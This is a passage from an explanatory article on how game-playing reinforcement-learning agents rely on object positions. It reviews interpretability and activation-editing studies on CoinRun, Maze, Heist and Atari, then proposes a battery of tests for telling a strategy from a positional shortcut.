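For example, if a = (3, 2) and v = (1, 0), then a′ = (0, 2). The edit removes the component along v before it reaches the later layers and leaves the rest unchanged. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail.

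| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased collisions with the intended object. This is much stronger evidence than a heat map, because each edit was expected to cause a specific failure and did. The buzzsaw edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed on 32.20 per cent of levels because of them. The edit had about 39 per cent of that effect, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws.

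The coin feature also shows how a channel's meaning can depend on location. This version of CoinRun shows the character's speed as two small squares in the top left corner of the image. The coin feature responds to coins in the right half of the screen, and also to the horizontal speed square when it is white, which means the character is running right at full speed. Coins never appeared in the left half of the screen during training. The later layers have separate weights for each location, so they can treat the same activation as a coin in one place and as a speed reading in another.

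None of this shows that the agent would have gone to a moved coin, because the researchers didn't move the coin. They point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way it would give nearly the same estimates in training, so a coin's contribution in ordinary levels is a poor guide to what the network would do with a coin on its own.

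The researchers suspected that CoinRun's varied arrangement of objects was the reason they had found object detectors. They proposed a "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data is diverse enough at that level. To test it, they varied the number of game levels used for training and trained two agents for each number. Two people then judged how many of each agent's features were interpretable. The table gives the averages.

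| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the judgements were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75 per cent. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

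If the hypothesis is right, it also helps explain why the agents ran past the coin. The platforms and enemies in CoinRun change position from level to level, but the coin is always at the end. Training on more of these levels doesn't separate the coin from its usual place, and the agents in the 2021 study still learned to run to the right after training on 100,000 of them.

### Cheese or corner

In the Procgen game Maze, a mouse starts in the bottom left corner and looks for a piece of cheese. The whole maze fits on the screen, so the cheese's position in the maze is also its position in the image, which isn't true of the coin in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to that corner.

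Other agents trained with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in that corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, a mouse trained to find cheese that was always somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 squares of the maze. They tested it with the cheese outside that area, in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split at a point they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so it hadn't simply learned to go to the corner.

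Three distances helped predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese: the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the cheese to the decision square, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The longer each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. A statistical model using all three predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese.

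Leaving out the cheese's distance from the corner lowered accuracy the most, to 75.9 per cent. This is a direct sign of location dependence, because the corner had no value in the test mazes. Leaving out either of the other two distances lowered accuracy by less than one point. Mini and colleagues suspect that the mouse is more likely to go for cheese that looks close, even when walls make the route long. The evidence for this is weaker, because straight-line distance and number of steps are strongly correlated (r = 0.886).

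The mouse's tendency to go to the corner is somewhat surprising. In training, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5-by-5 region, so a mouse that went to the corner square and stopped would often have missed it. One of the researchers argued in an online discussion that the network must therefore have learned several goals that become active in different situations. But the network could also have learned a single two-stage rule, in which the mouse heads for the upper right and then goes to the cheese once it is close. That rule would lose no reward in training, and it fits the test results fairly well, since the mouse more often reached cheese that was near the corner or near the decision square. The two accounts may largely describe the same behaviour in different ways.

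### Channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. A layer about halfway through the network's 15 convolutional layers has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers compared the grids before and after moving the cheese and found 11 channels with positive values at the cheese's location. These channels are clear examples of location-dependent features, because the positive values move across the grid with the cheese.

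To check that the rest of the network uses these channels as a record of the cheese's location, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with activations from a different maze. If only the location matters, the swap should make little difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 per cent when it was somewhere else. The changes when the cheese was in the same place suggest that the channels also carry some other information.

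The effect was less striking when averaged over every square in 30 mazes. The swap changed the action probabilities by 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26 per cent when it was elsewhere. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.60 and 0.54 per cent, respectively. The cheese's location therefore made a difference only for the cheese channels, and the difference was modest. Most squares in a maze allow only one sensible move, which may be why the effect appears mainly at the decision square.

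The researchers could also redirect the mouse without moving the cheese. When they set one activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to a target square. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on a three-step path give (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.71.

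In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per step of following the direct path to the target was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. Over ten steps, these give about a 1.3 per cent and a 2.6 per cent chance of staying on the path. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also detect cheese in ways that the researchers had not found. All the methods worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner, so the corner still influenced the agent even when the edits moved the apparent cheese.

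Mini and colleagues also recorded the activations with and without cheese while the mouse was at its starting point, and subtracted the difference, or "cheese vector", at every later step. In 100 mazes, this made moves towards the cheese much less likely. A vector from one maze also worked in others, but only when their cheese was within about two squares of its location in the first maze. Adding the vector had no effect.

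### A goal or a belief about location

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as part of the network's representation of a goal. When the team first published its results online in early 2023, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation rather than just its belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the agent's belief about its location but not how strongly the agent is motivated to reach it.

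One of the researchers replied that redirecting the agent's motivation includes changing where it "thinks" the cheese is. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse to a particular place, which is the cheese's location if there is any cheese. He argued that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation when examined one at a time. Another member of the team thought the channels trigger slightly different computations, each of which leads the mouse to the cheese under somewhat different conditions.

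The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simple parts but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing its beliefs could affect its behaviour in many ways. The researcher agreed, and said he was mainly interested in how training forms such circuits.

The experiments fit the reader's interpretation well. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, although not in every maze. Adding the vector has no effect, which is expected if the network already registers the cheese fully. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse usually went to the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese that is far away. These results suggest that the network has a signal for the cheese's location that later layers act on.

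An experimenter could test this by training the agent further with a penalty for touching the cheese. If the 11 channels still marked the cheese after the mouse learned to avoid it, they would represent only its location, and the preference would be elsewhere in the network. If the channels changed, that would support calling them part of a goal.

The post *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looks beyond the cheese channels. It compares activations in two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the mouse should go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. The cheese is in the same place in both, so any difference in activations must come from the wall and its effect on the route. A channel that responds identically in both mazes can't carry the difference between the two moves. This comparison drew attention to channel 121.

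It is unclear how widely redirection works. In *can we change the goals of a toy rl agent*, researchers tried it on a transformer with 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They used probes to look for representations of intermediate goals and tried to redirect the agent through them, with little success, but they found small sets of weights that determined which rewards the agent pursued.

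### An agent with several keys to collect

The Procgen game Heist has several targets. The player collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens the matching locks and then reaches a gem. In 2026, researchers trained a reduced Impala-CNN, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, on this game and looked for the equivalent of the cheese channels.

The network's activations were recorded along one fixed path in a T-shaped maze, with different objects placed at the end. The same channels responded to all the objects, at different strengths. The activations for different objects rose and fell together along the path, with average correlations of 0.956 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fifth.

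The researchers tested whether the strength of the activations determines the target by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. They used a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where the agent could go straight to any object and the order no longer mattered. With the activations unchanged, the agent took the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fifth convolutional layer made it take the green key first in 94 per cent of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52 per cent. It could still find its way around the maze, although at extreme values it more often collected nothing.

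The activation maps suggested an explanation. Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. After it collected an object, the activations around that spot rose to nearly zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Raising all the activations therefore makes the network's internal state resemble the one it has later in the game, when the blue key is already gone. This doesn't explain why lowering them leads the agent to the red key, and the researchers say they are unsure.

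They tested the explanation by setting the activations in chosen regions to zero, as if the agent had finished there. The maze itself didn't change, but the agent avoided those regions and went to the remaining one every time. When the objects were shuffled among the arms of the maze, editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of a region in every trial, whichever object was there.

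These features depend on location but are not necessarily positional shortcuts, since they follow the corridors of each new maze and change as the agent makes progress. The agent's tendency to take the blue key first is closer to a shortcut because the locks forced that order in training, though this shortcut depends on order rather than location.

The researchers state several limits. They studied one game and one small architecture, and took most of their results from a single saved copy of the network. The general pattern of negative regions appeared in other copies, but the roles of individual channels changed during training. Adding a constant to a whole layer produces activations unlike those in normal play, so it may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses. Setting a region to zero gives better evidence because zero is within the normal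 range. The difference from the cheese channels could come from having several targets or from using a smaller network.

### Reading positions from Atari networks

Atari games offer fewer variations to test, but researchers can compare a network's activations with the true positions in the console's memory. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) uses the source code of 22 games to label the relevant memory values. With these labels, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a variable, such as the ball's horizontal position, from a weighted sum of the network's activations. If the probe predicts the position well on new frames, the activations contain it in an easily readable form.

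*Unsupervised Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023) uses the same approach in 20 games, with separate categories for the positions of the player's character, small objects and other objects. Distinguishing small objects is useful in games like Breakout, where the ball covers only a few pixels. However, both studies are about networks that learn from images without reward, and the 2023 study used frames from agents playing at random. Their probes can show that a convolutional network is able to record positions, but not that an agent trained to play records the same ones.

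A successful probe also does not show how an agent uses the information. In the Heist study, probes on the fourth convolutional layer identified the current target with 99.3 per cent accuracy, but showing that the agent's route depended on the marked regions required editing the activations.

A probe can also find only what a researcher has thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the agent's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. DuPlessie (2025), in *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, trained such autoencoders on DQN agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. The agents' networks were small, with about 880,000 parameters, and had learned basic strategies such as fleeing from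 nearby ghosts.

Some of the features were interpretable. One was active in a group of similar game situations and pushed the agent towards some directions and away from others. But many features were "dead", meaning they never became active. Across 24 agents, the best players consistently had about 400 to 550 live features, and agents with more tended to play worse. DuPlessie suggests that the game may need only about 400 features, or that the network may not store more features than its 512 neurons can hold separately. Alternatively, the autoencoders might have failed to generalise. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (2026), the published version of the work, also reports interpretable features and many dead ones.

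These counts don't show whether the live features depend on location. A feature that is active when a ghost approaches in one corridor could represent danger from any nearby ghost, or only that particular arrangement of the maze. Moving Ms. Pac-Man and the ghost together to a similar corridor would help distinguish these possibilities. The Amidar tests lacked this kind of comparison.

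## Telling a strategy from a positional shortcut

An agent that fails when someone moves an object may have learned a rule that depends on the object's position. It may also have received an image its network could not process, or the game may have become harder. To attribute the failure to a positional shortcut, an experimenter needs a definition of the term that excludes the other two explanations.

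*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Unlike rules that fit only the training examples, shortcuts also work on new examples from the same source, so ordinary tests don't reveal them. The intended rule keeps working when the source changes.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all gave the right answer in training, and the network had learned location. Geirhos and colleagues overstate the case when they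 add that a convolutional network could not take this shortcut. Kayhan and van Gemert's convolutional network learned how high in the image its coloured blocks were, and the Nature-CNN has separate weights for every cell of its flattened feature map.

For a game-playing agent, the definition comes down to four criteria:

- The agent plays well when objects are in their usual places.
- The experimenter moves something but preserves the relations that determine the right action, and a good player can still score about as well.
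- The agent now fails, or keeps choosing the action that suited the old layout.
- A change that is just as unfamiliar but moves nothing does not cause the same failure.

An agent with a strategy meets the first two criteria but not the third, because its actions depend on the relations between objects. Moving only the paddle in Breakout may change the right action, so the experimenter has to work out the new right action before running the test.

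*HackAtari* (2024), an early description of the collection of altered games, equates shortcut learning in reinforcement learning with goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation more narrowly. Under their definition, an agent that can no longer find the ball has a capability failure, even if a shortcut caused it.

### Failing an easier game

Delfosse and colleagues argue that an agent's failure on a simplified game shows that it had been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. The simplified game is no harder than the original, so difficulty can't explain the lower score. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The researchers stopped all the cars, which makes crossing trivial, and they list this version among the simple tasks that agents fail.

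This is a strong argument that the agents' rules are narrower than their scores suggest, but the rules could be narrow without depending on location on the screen. An agent might have learned to wait until the car in front of it has passed. That rule depends on where the car is relative to the agent and works in ordinary Freeway, but if the cars were stopped, the agent would wait forever.

The human comparison could also hide a modest increase in difficulty, because people played the altered game last, when they had the most practice. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The samples are also small, with 128 people spread over 15 games, or eight or nine players per game.

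One could argue that the agents learned nothing wrongly, because they were trained only to maximise the expected discounted reward in one particular game. If two policies give the same action probabilities in every state that the first can reach from the training game's starting states, they reach the same states with the same probabilities and so have the same expected reward. They can differ in any way in states that never occur, such as a Breakout court with the wall shifted sideways. If the opponent's paddle in Pong always follows the ball, an agent that tracks the paddle has found a good solution to the problem it was given, although the designer wanted something else and did not include it in the reward.

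The mathematics is correct, and it is a good reason not to call a shortcut a malfunction, but it does not make the shortcut harmless, because the agent will still fail when the layout changes. The defence also assumes that the agent is close to optimal in its own game, which is often untrue. The DQN agent that Delfosse and colleagues tested in Breakout averaged 123 points, although the first wall alone is worth 432, so a better rule would have earned it more reward in the same game.

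Atrey and colleagues raise the separate difficulty that an agent's categories may not match the variables from which the game draws the screen. People see a tunnel as one kind of thing wherever it is. Training only on pixels and reward gives a network no particular reason to group a gap on the left with a gap on the right. The network may instead respond to a mixture, such as missing bricks at the far left while the ball is rising. The CoinRun agent had such a mixed feature, which responded both to coins and to a speed indicator. If a network responds to mixtures like these and never represented the tunnel as an object, moving the tunnel doesn't show it a familiar object in a new place.

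If so, it would be a mistake to say that the agent "thinks" the tunnel is still on the left. But the agent's categories don't affect whether it can play with the tunnel on the right. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", so a claim about a shortcut should specify the changes that the agent is supposed to handle. "This agent returns the ball towards gaps in the left third of the wall but not elsewhere" is more precise than "This agent has a positional shortcut", and an experiment can refute it without assuming anything about how the network divides up the screen.

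### Unfamiliar images and the recoloured Breakout

The main objection to all tests that move objects is that any unfamiliar image might make a network fail. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, provide the best evidence for this objection. They trained an A3C agent on Breakout and changed the background in four ways that didn't affect the game or move the ball, paddle or bricks. The table gives the agent's scores without further training, first on the altered images and then with a second network translating each altered frame back into an ordinary one.

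| Background | Altered image | Translated back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 302 | – |
| One brick-sized rectangle added | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves between three places | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left | 0 | 338 |

The agent used the same policy in both columns, so it had not lost the ability to play Breakout, but it could not use that ability when the image contained an extra rectangle. The translated scores are somewhat inflated because Gamrian and Goldberg used the agent's score to choose the best version of the translator, but this can't explain a difference of about 300 points.

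If adding a rectangle can also lower the score, a low score after someone moves the wall is weak evidence that the network learned a rule about the wall's position. But the rectangle may itself have triggered a rule about position. In ordinary Breakout, only the ball appears between the wall and the paddle, so a network could learn to treat any bright mark there as the ball. The experiment did not test this explanation.

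Delfosse and colleagues' recolouring of Breakout works as a control for the objection. Their DQN agent scored 123 in the ordinary game, 144 with all the bricks red, and 4 with the paddle and ball red.

The rise from 123 to 144 could easily be chance. With 30 games in each condition, a 21-point difference is within two standard errors if the standard deviation of single-game scores is above about 40. The 119-point fall would be within two standard errors only if the standard deviation were above 230, nearly twice the average score.

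The result with red bricks shows that not every visible change to the picture ruins this agent. The wall covers far more of the screen than the paddle and ball do, and it is never a single colour in ordinary play. If the same agent failed when the wall moved sideways, the wall's unfamiliarity alone would be a poor explanation.

The control does not show that the agent would cope with every unfamiliar image. Shifting the wall changes how it lines up with the network's sampling grid, and repainting it in place does not test that. The score of 4 does not indicate a positional shortcut either, since nothing moved. The ordinary paddle and ball are already a shade of red, and the standard input is grey, so the network probably received them at an unfamiliar brightness and could no longer detect them reliably, which is a failure of perception.

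A control result for one agent also can't be assumed to hold for another. Recolouring the bricks did not hurt this DQN agent's performance, but it ruined the performance of the DQN agents in *Attention Trajectories* at some stages of training. The two studies may have differed in the new colours and in the agents. An experimenter who wants to interpret an agent's response to a moved object therefore has to run the control on the same agent.

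### A battery of tests

No single test distinguishes a strategy, a positional shortcut and general fragility, but each predicts a different pattern of results across several tests. In the table, a "cue" is something that could mark a place on the screen without affecting play, such as a decoration in a corner or the score digits in Amidar.

| Test | Strategy | Positional shortcut | General fragility |
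|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the whole scene | Same action, score holds | Wrong action, suited to the old places | Score falls, errors show no pattern |
| Shift one object | Action changes to fit the new relation | Action stays as it was, or fits the old place | Score falls, errors show no pattern |
| Mirror the scene | Mirrored action, or one just as good | Fails, unless training covered both sides equally | Score falls |
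| Remove a suspected cue | Score holds | Score falls if the agent used the cue | Score falls |
| Make an equally novel but irrelevant change | Score holds | Score holds | Score falls |
| Train a fresh agent on the variant | Shows the attainable score | Shows the attainable score | Shows the attainable score |

Evaluations should use both shifts, because an agent can pass the whole-scene shift by ignoring the object in question, as a Breakout agent with a fixed routine might ignore the paddle. Shifting only that object reveals this. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) built several Breakout variants of the second kind for *Schema Networks*, including one with an offset paddle and one with an extra wall in the middle of the court. Objects appear in new positions, but they move and earn reward as before.

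The size of the shift also matters, because a shift of exactly eight input pixels preserves the objects' alignment with the filters in the Nature-CNN. Comparing shifts of four and eight pixels would therefore show how much misalignment affects play. If the agent plays well after a shift of eight pixels but not after a shift of four, misalignment is the more likely cause, because the larger shift should disrupt a rule based on position more.

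Animal psychologists have long removed suspected cues to test whether an animal relies on them. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the different paints, and they could no longer find their way when the experimenters controlled for smell. Hiding the opponent in Pong was a similar test. If an agent fails after an object is removed, the novelty control is needed here too, because the agent may fail simply because the screen without that object is unfamiliar.

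"Equally novel" is the hardest condition to meet. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to detect whether two sets of images differ. But a classifier could probably distinguish both a slightly shifted wall and a completely repainted one from the original without error, so its accuracy wouldn't show which change was larger. An experimenter could instead measure how much each change alters the values in the agent's last convolutional layer, and choose a control that alters them at least as much as the move does.

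The fresh agent guards against a variant that is simply harder. If S_old is the original agent's score on the variant, S_fresh the score of an agent trained on the variant from the start, and R the score of random play there, the share of the attainable lead that the original agent achieves is

K = (S_old − R) / (S_fresh − R)

Suppose an agent's score falls from 400 to 120 on a variant where random play earns nothing and a fresh agent reaches 200. The agent has lost 70 per cent of its score but still earns 60 per cent of what the fresh agent does (K = 0.6), so much of the loss comes from the variant being harder. Gamrian and Goldberg's rectangle is a much clearer case, because fresh agents consistently scored more than 300 with it on the screen, while the original agent scored 3.

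The fresh agent must start from random weights. Gamrian and Goldberg also continued training the original network on the altered games. At best it learned no faster than a new network, and with the rectangle it struggled to pass 200 points in 60 million frames, while new networks passed 300 in the same number. Using the retrained agent as the benchmark would therefore underestimate the attainable score. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* instead trains an expert from scratch on each variant of Breakout and reports every transferred agent's score as a percentage of that expert's.

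Geirhos and colleagues say that a good test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be one that most current models fail. The last requirement makes sense for a benchmark that should stay challenging. It is less useful for diagnosing one agent, because a test that every agent fails may be impossible to pass even with a sound strategy.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" adapts Morgan's Canon, a principle from animal psychology, into a warning against crediting a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains its behavior. In these games, the principle puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an agent has a strategy. But it doesn't favor a positional shortcut over general fragility, because general fragility is the simpler explanation.

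### Applying the battery to the Breakout tunnel

One hypothesis about the tunnel is that the agent aims at gaps wherever they are, and another is that it habitually returns the ball to one part of the screen. The table gives the ball's predicted path under each hypothesis and what researchers have measured so far.

| Test | Aims at gaps | Returns to a habitual place | What researchers have measured |
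|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the whole image eight pixels right, leaving the game alone | Ball still goes to the gap | Ball lands about two bricks to the left of the usual spot | Not reported |
| Shift the wall only | Ball follows the gap | Ball goes to the old place | Saliency only |
| Mirror the wall, ball and paddle | Ball goes to the mirrored gap | Ball tends to go to the old side | Saliency only |
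| Fill the gap with bricks | Fewer balls go there | As many balls go there as before | Not reported |
| Repaint the bricks in place | No change | No change | Scores only, on other agents |
| Train a fresh agent on walls with the gap elsewhere | Shows how well an agent can use that gap | Same | Not reported |

The prediction in the first row follows from the size of the image. Eight input pixels correspond to about 15 console pixels, or two bricks, so an agent that sends the ball to a fixed place in its input would miss its usual column by about two bricks. An agent that failed to return the ball at all would fit neither hypothesis.

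Foley and colleagues' test with prepared tunnels doesn't fit neatly into any row, because they changed single columns instead of moving a wall, but they did measure play. Their PPO agents kept sending the ball to certain places, which supports the habit explanation. The saliency results also support it, but more weakly, because a saliency map can change a great deal while the agent's play stays the same.

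A saliency score can fall sharply without any change in the agent's action. Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest logit, and "left" has a logit of 5 while the other actions have 1. Blurring the tunnel lowers "left" to 2, so the tunnel's saliency score is ½ × 3² = 4.5. After the wall moves, "left" has a logit of 4, and blurring the tunnel lowers it to 3, so the score is ½ × 1² = 0.5. The score has fallen by eight ninths, but the agent goes left before and after the wall moves, with or without the blur. Even when the action changes, the ball may end up in the same column, because the paddle often has several frames to correct its position.

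The missing tests are not difficult to run. Toybox can already move the wall or fill a gap, and the whole-image shift requires only changing the network's input. Training the fresh agent would take the most computing time, and that agent matters most if the moved gap is hard to reach.

### Partial reliance on position

The battery's predictions describe pure cases, but an agent can combine a strategy with a shortcut. The toy game from the first section shows why training may leave the two mixed. The ball lands at b, the paddle starts at p, and p is always 40 in training. Suppose the network computes

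z = u (b − p) + v (b − 40)

and moves right if z is above 10, left if z is below −10, and otherwise stays. The first term is relational and the second depends on the ball's absolute position. In training p = 40, so

z = (u + v)(b − 40)

Only the sum u + v affects the reward, so a network with u = 1 and v = 0 plays exactly like one with u = 0.6 and v = 0.4, and training on these scenes can't favour either.

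If the ball and paddle shift together by t units, a ball directly above the paddle still has b − p = 0, so z = vt. With v = 0.4, a shift of 20 gives z = 8, and the agent correctly stays. A shift of 30 gives z = 12, so the agent moves right and misses. At that shift it also misses a ball that lands 20 units to the left of the paddle, because z = −20 + 12 = −8 and the agent stays. It still catches a ball 20 units to the right. Its success rate therefore drops from three balls in three to one in three once the shift passes 25 units, although its rule has not changed.

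The agent would seem to have a sound strategy if tested only at a shift of 20, but to rely on position if tested only at a shift of 30. Testing a range of distances reveals that it combines the two. If v were 0.1, the agent would first fail at a shift of 100 units. That might be beyond the edge of the screen, in which case its remaining reliance on position would never affect its play.

An agent's reliance on position can also vary between situations. It may use the distance between ball and paddle when they are in the middle of the court, where training provided many combinations of their positions, but use absolute position near the edges, where training provided few. An average score would hide this difference, so the results should be broken down by object position.

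A gradual decline is hard to interpret without such a breakdown. The IMPALA agent's modest losses when the Space Invaders shields moved could mean that it gives the shields' position a small weight in every decision, or that it depends on it completely in only a few situations.
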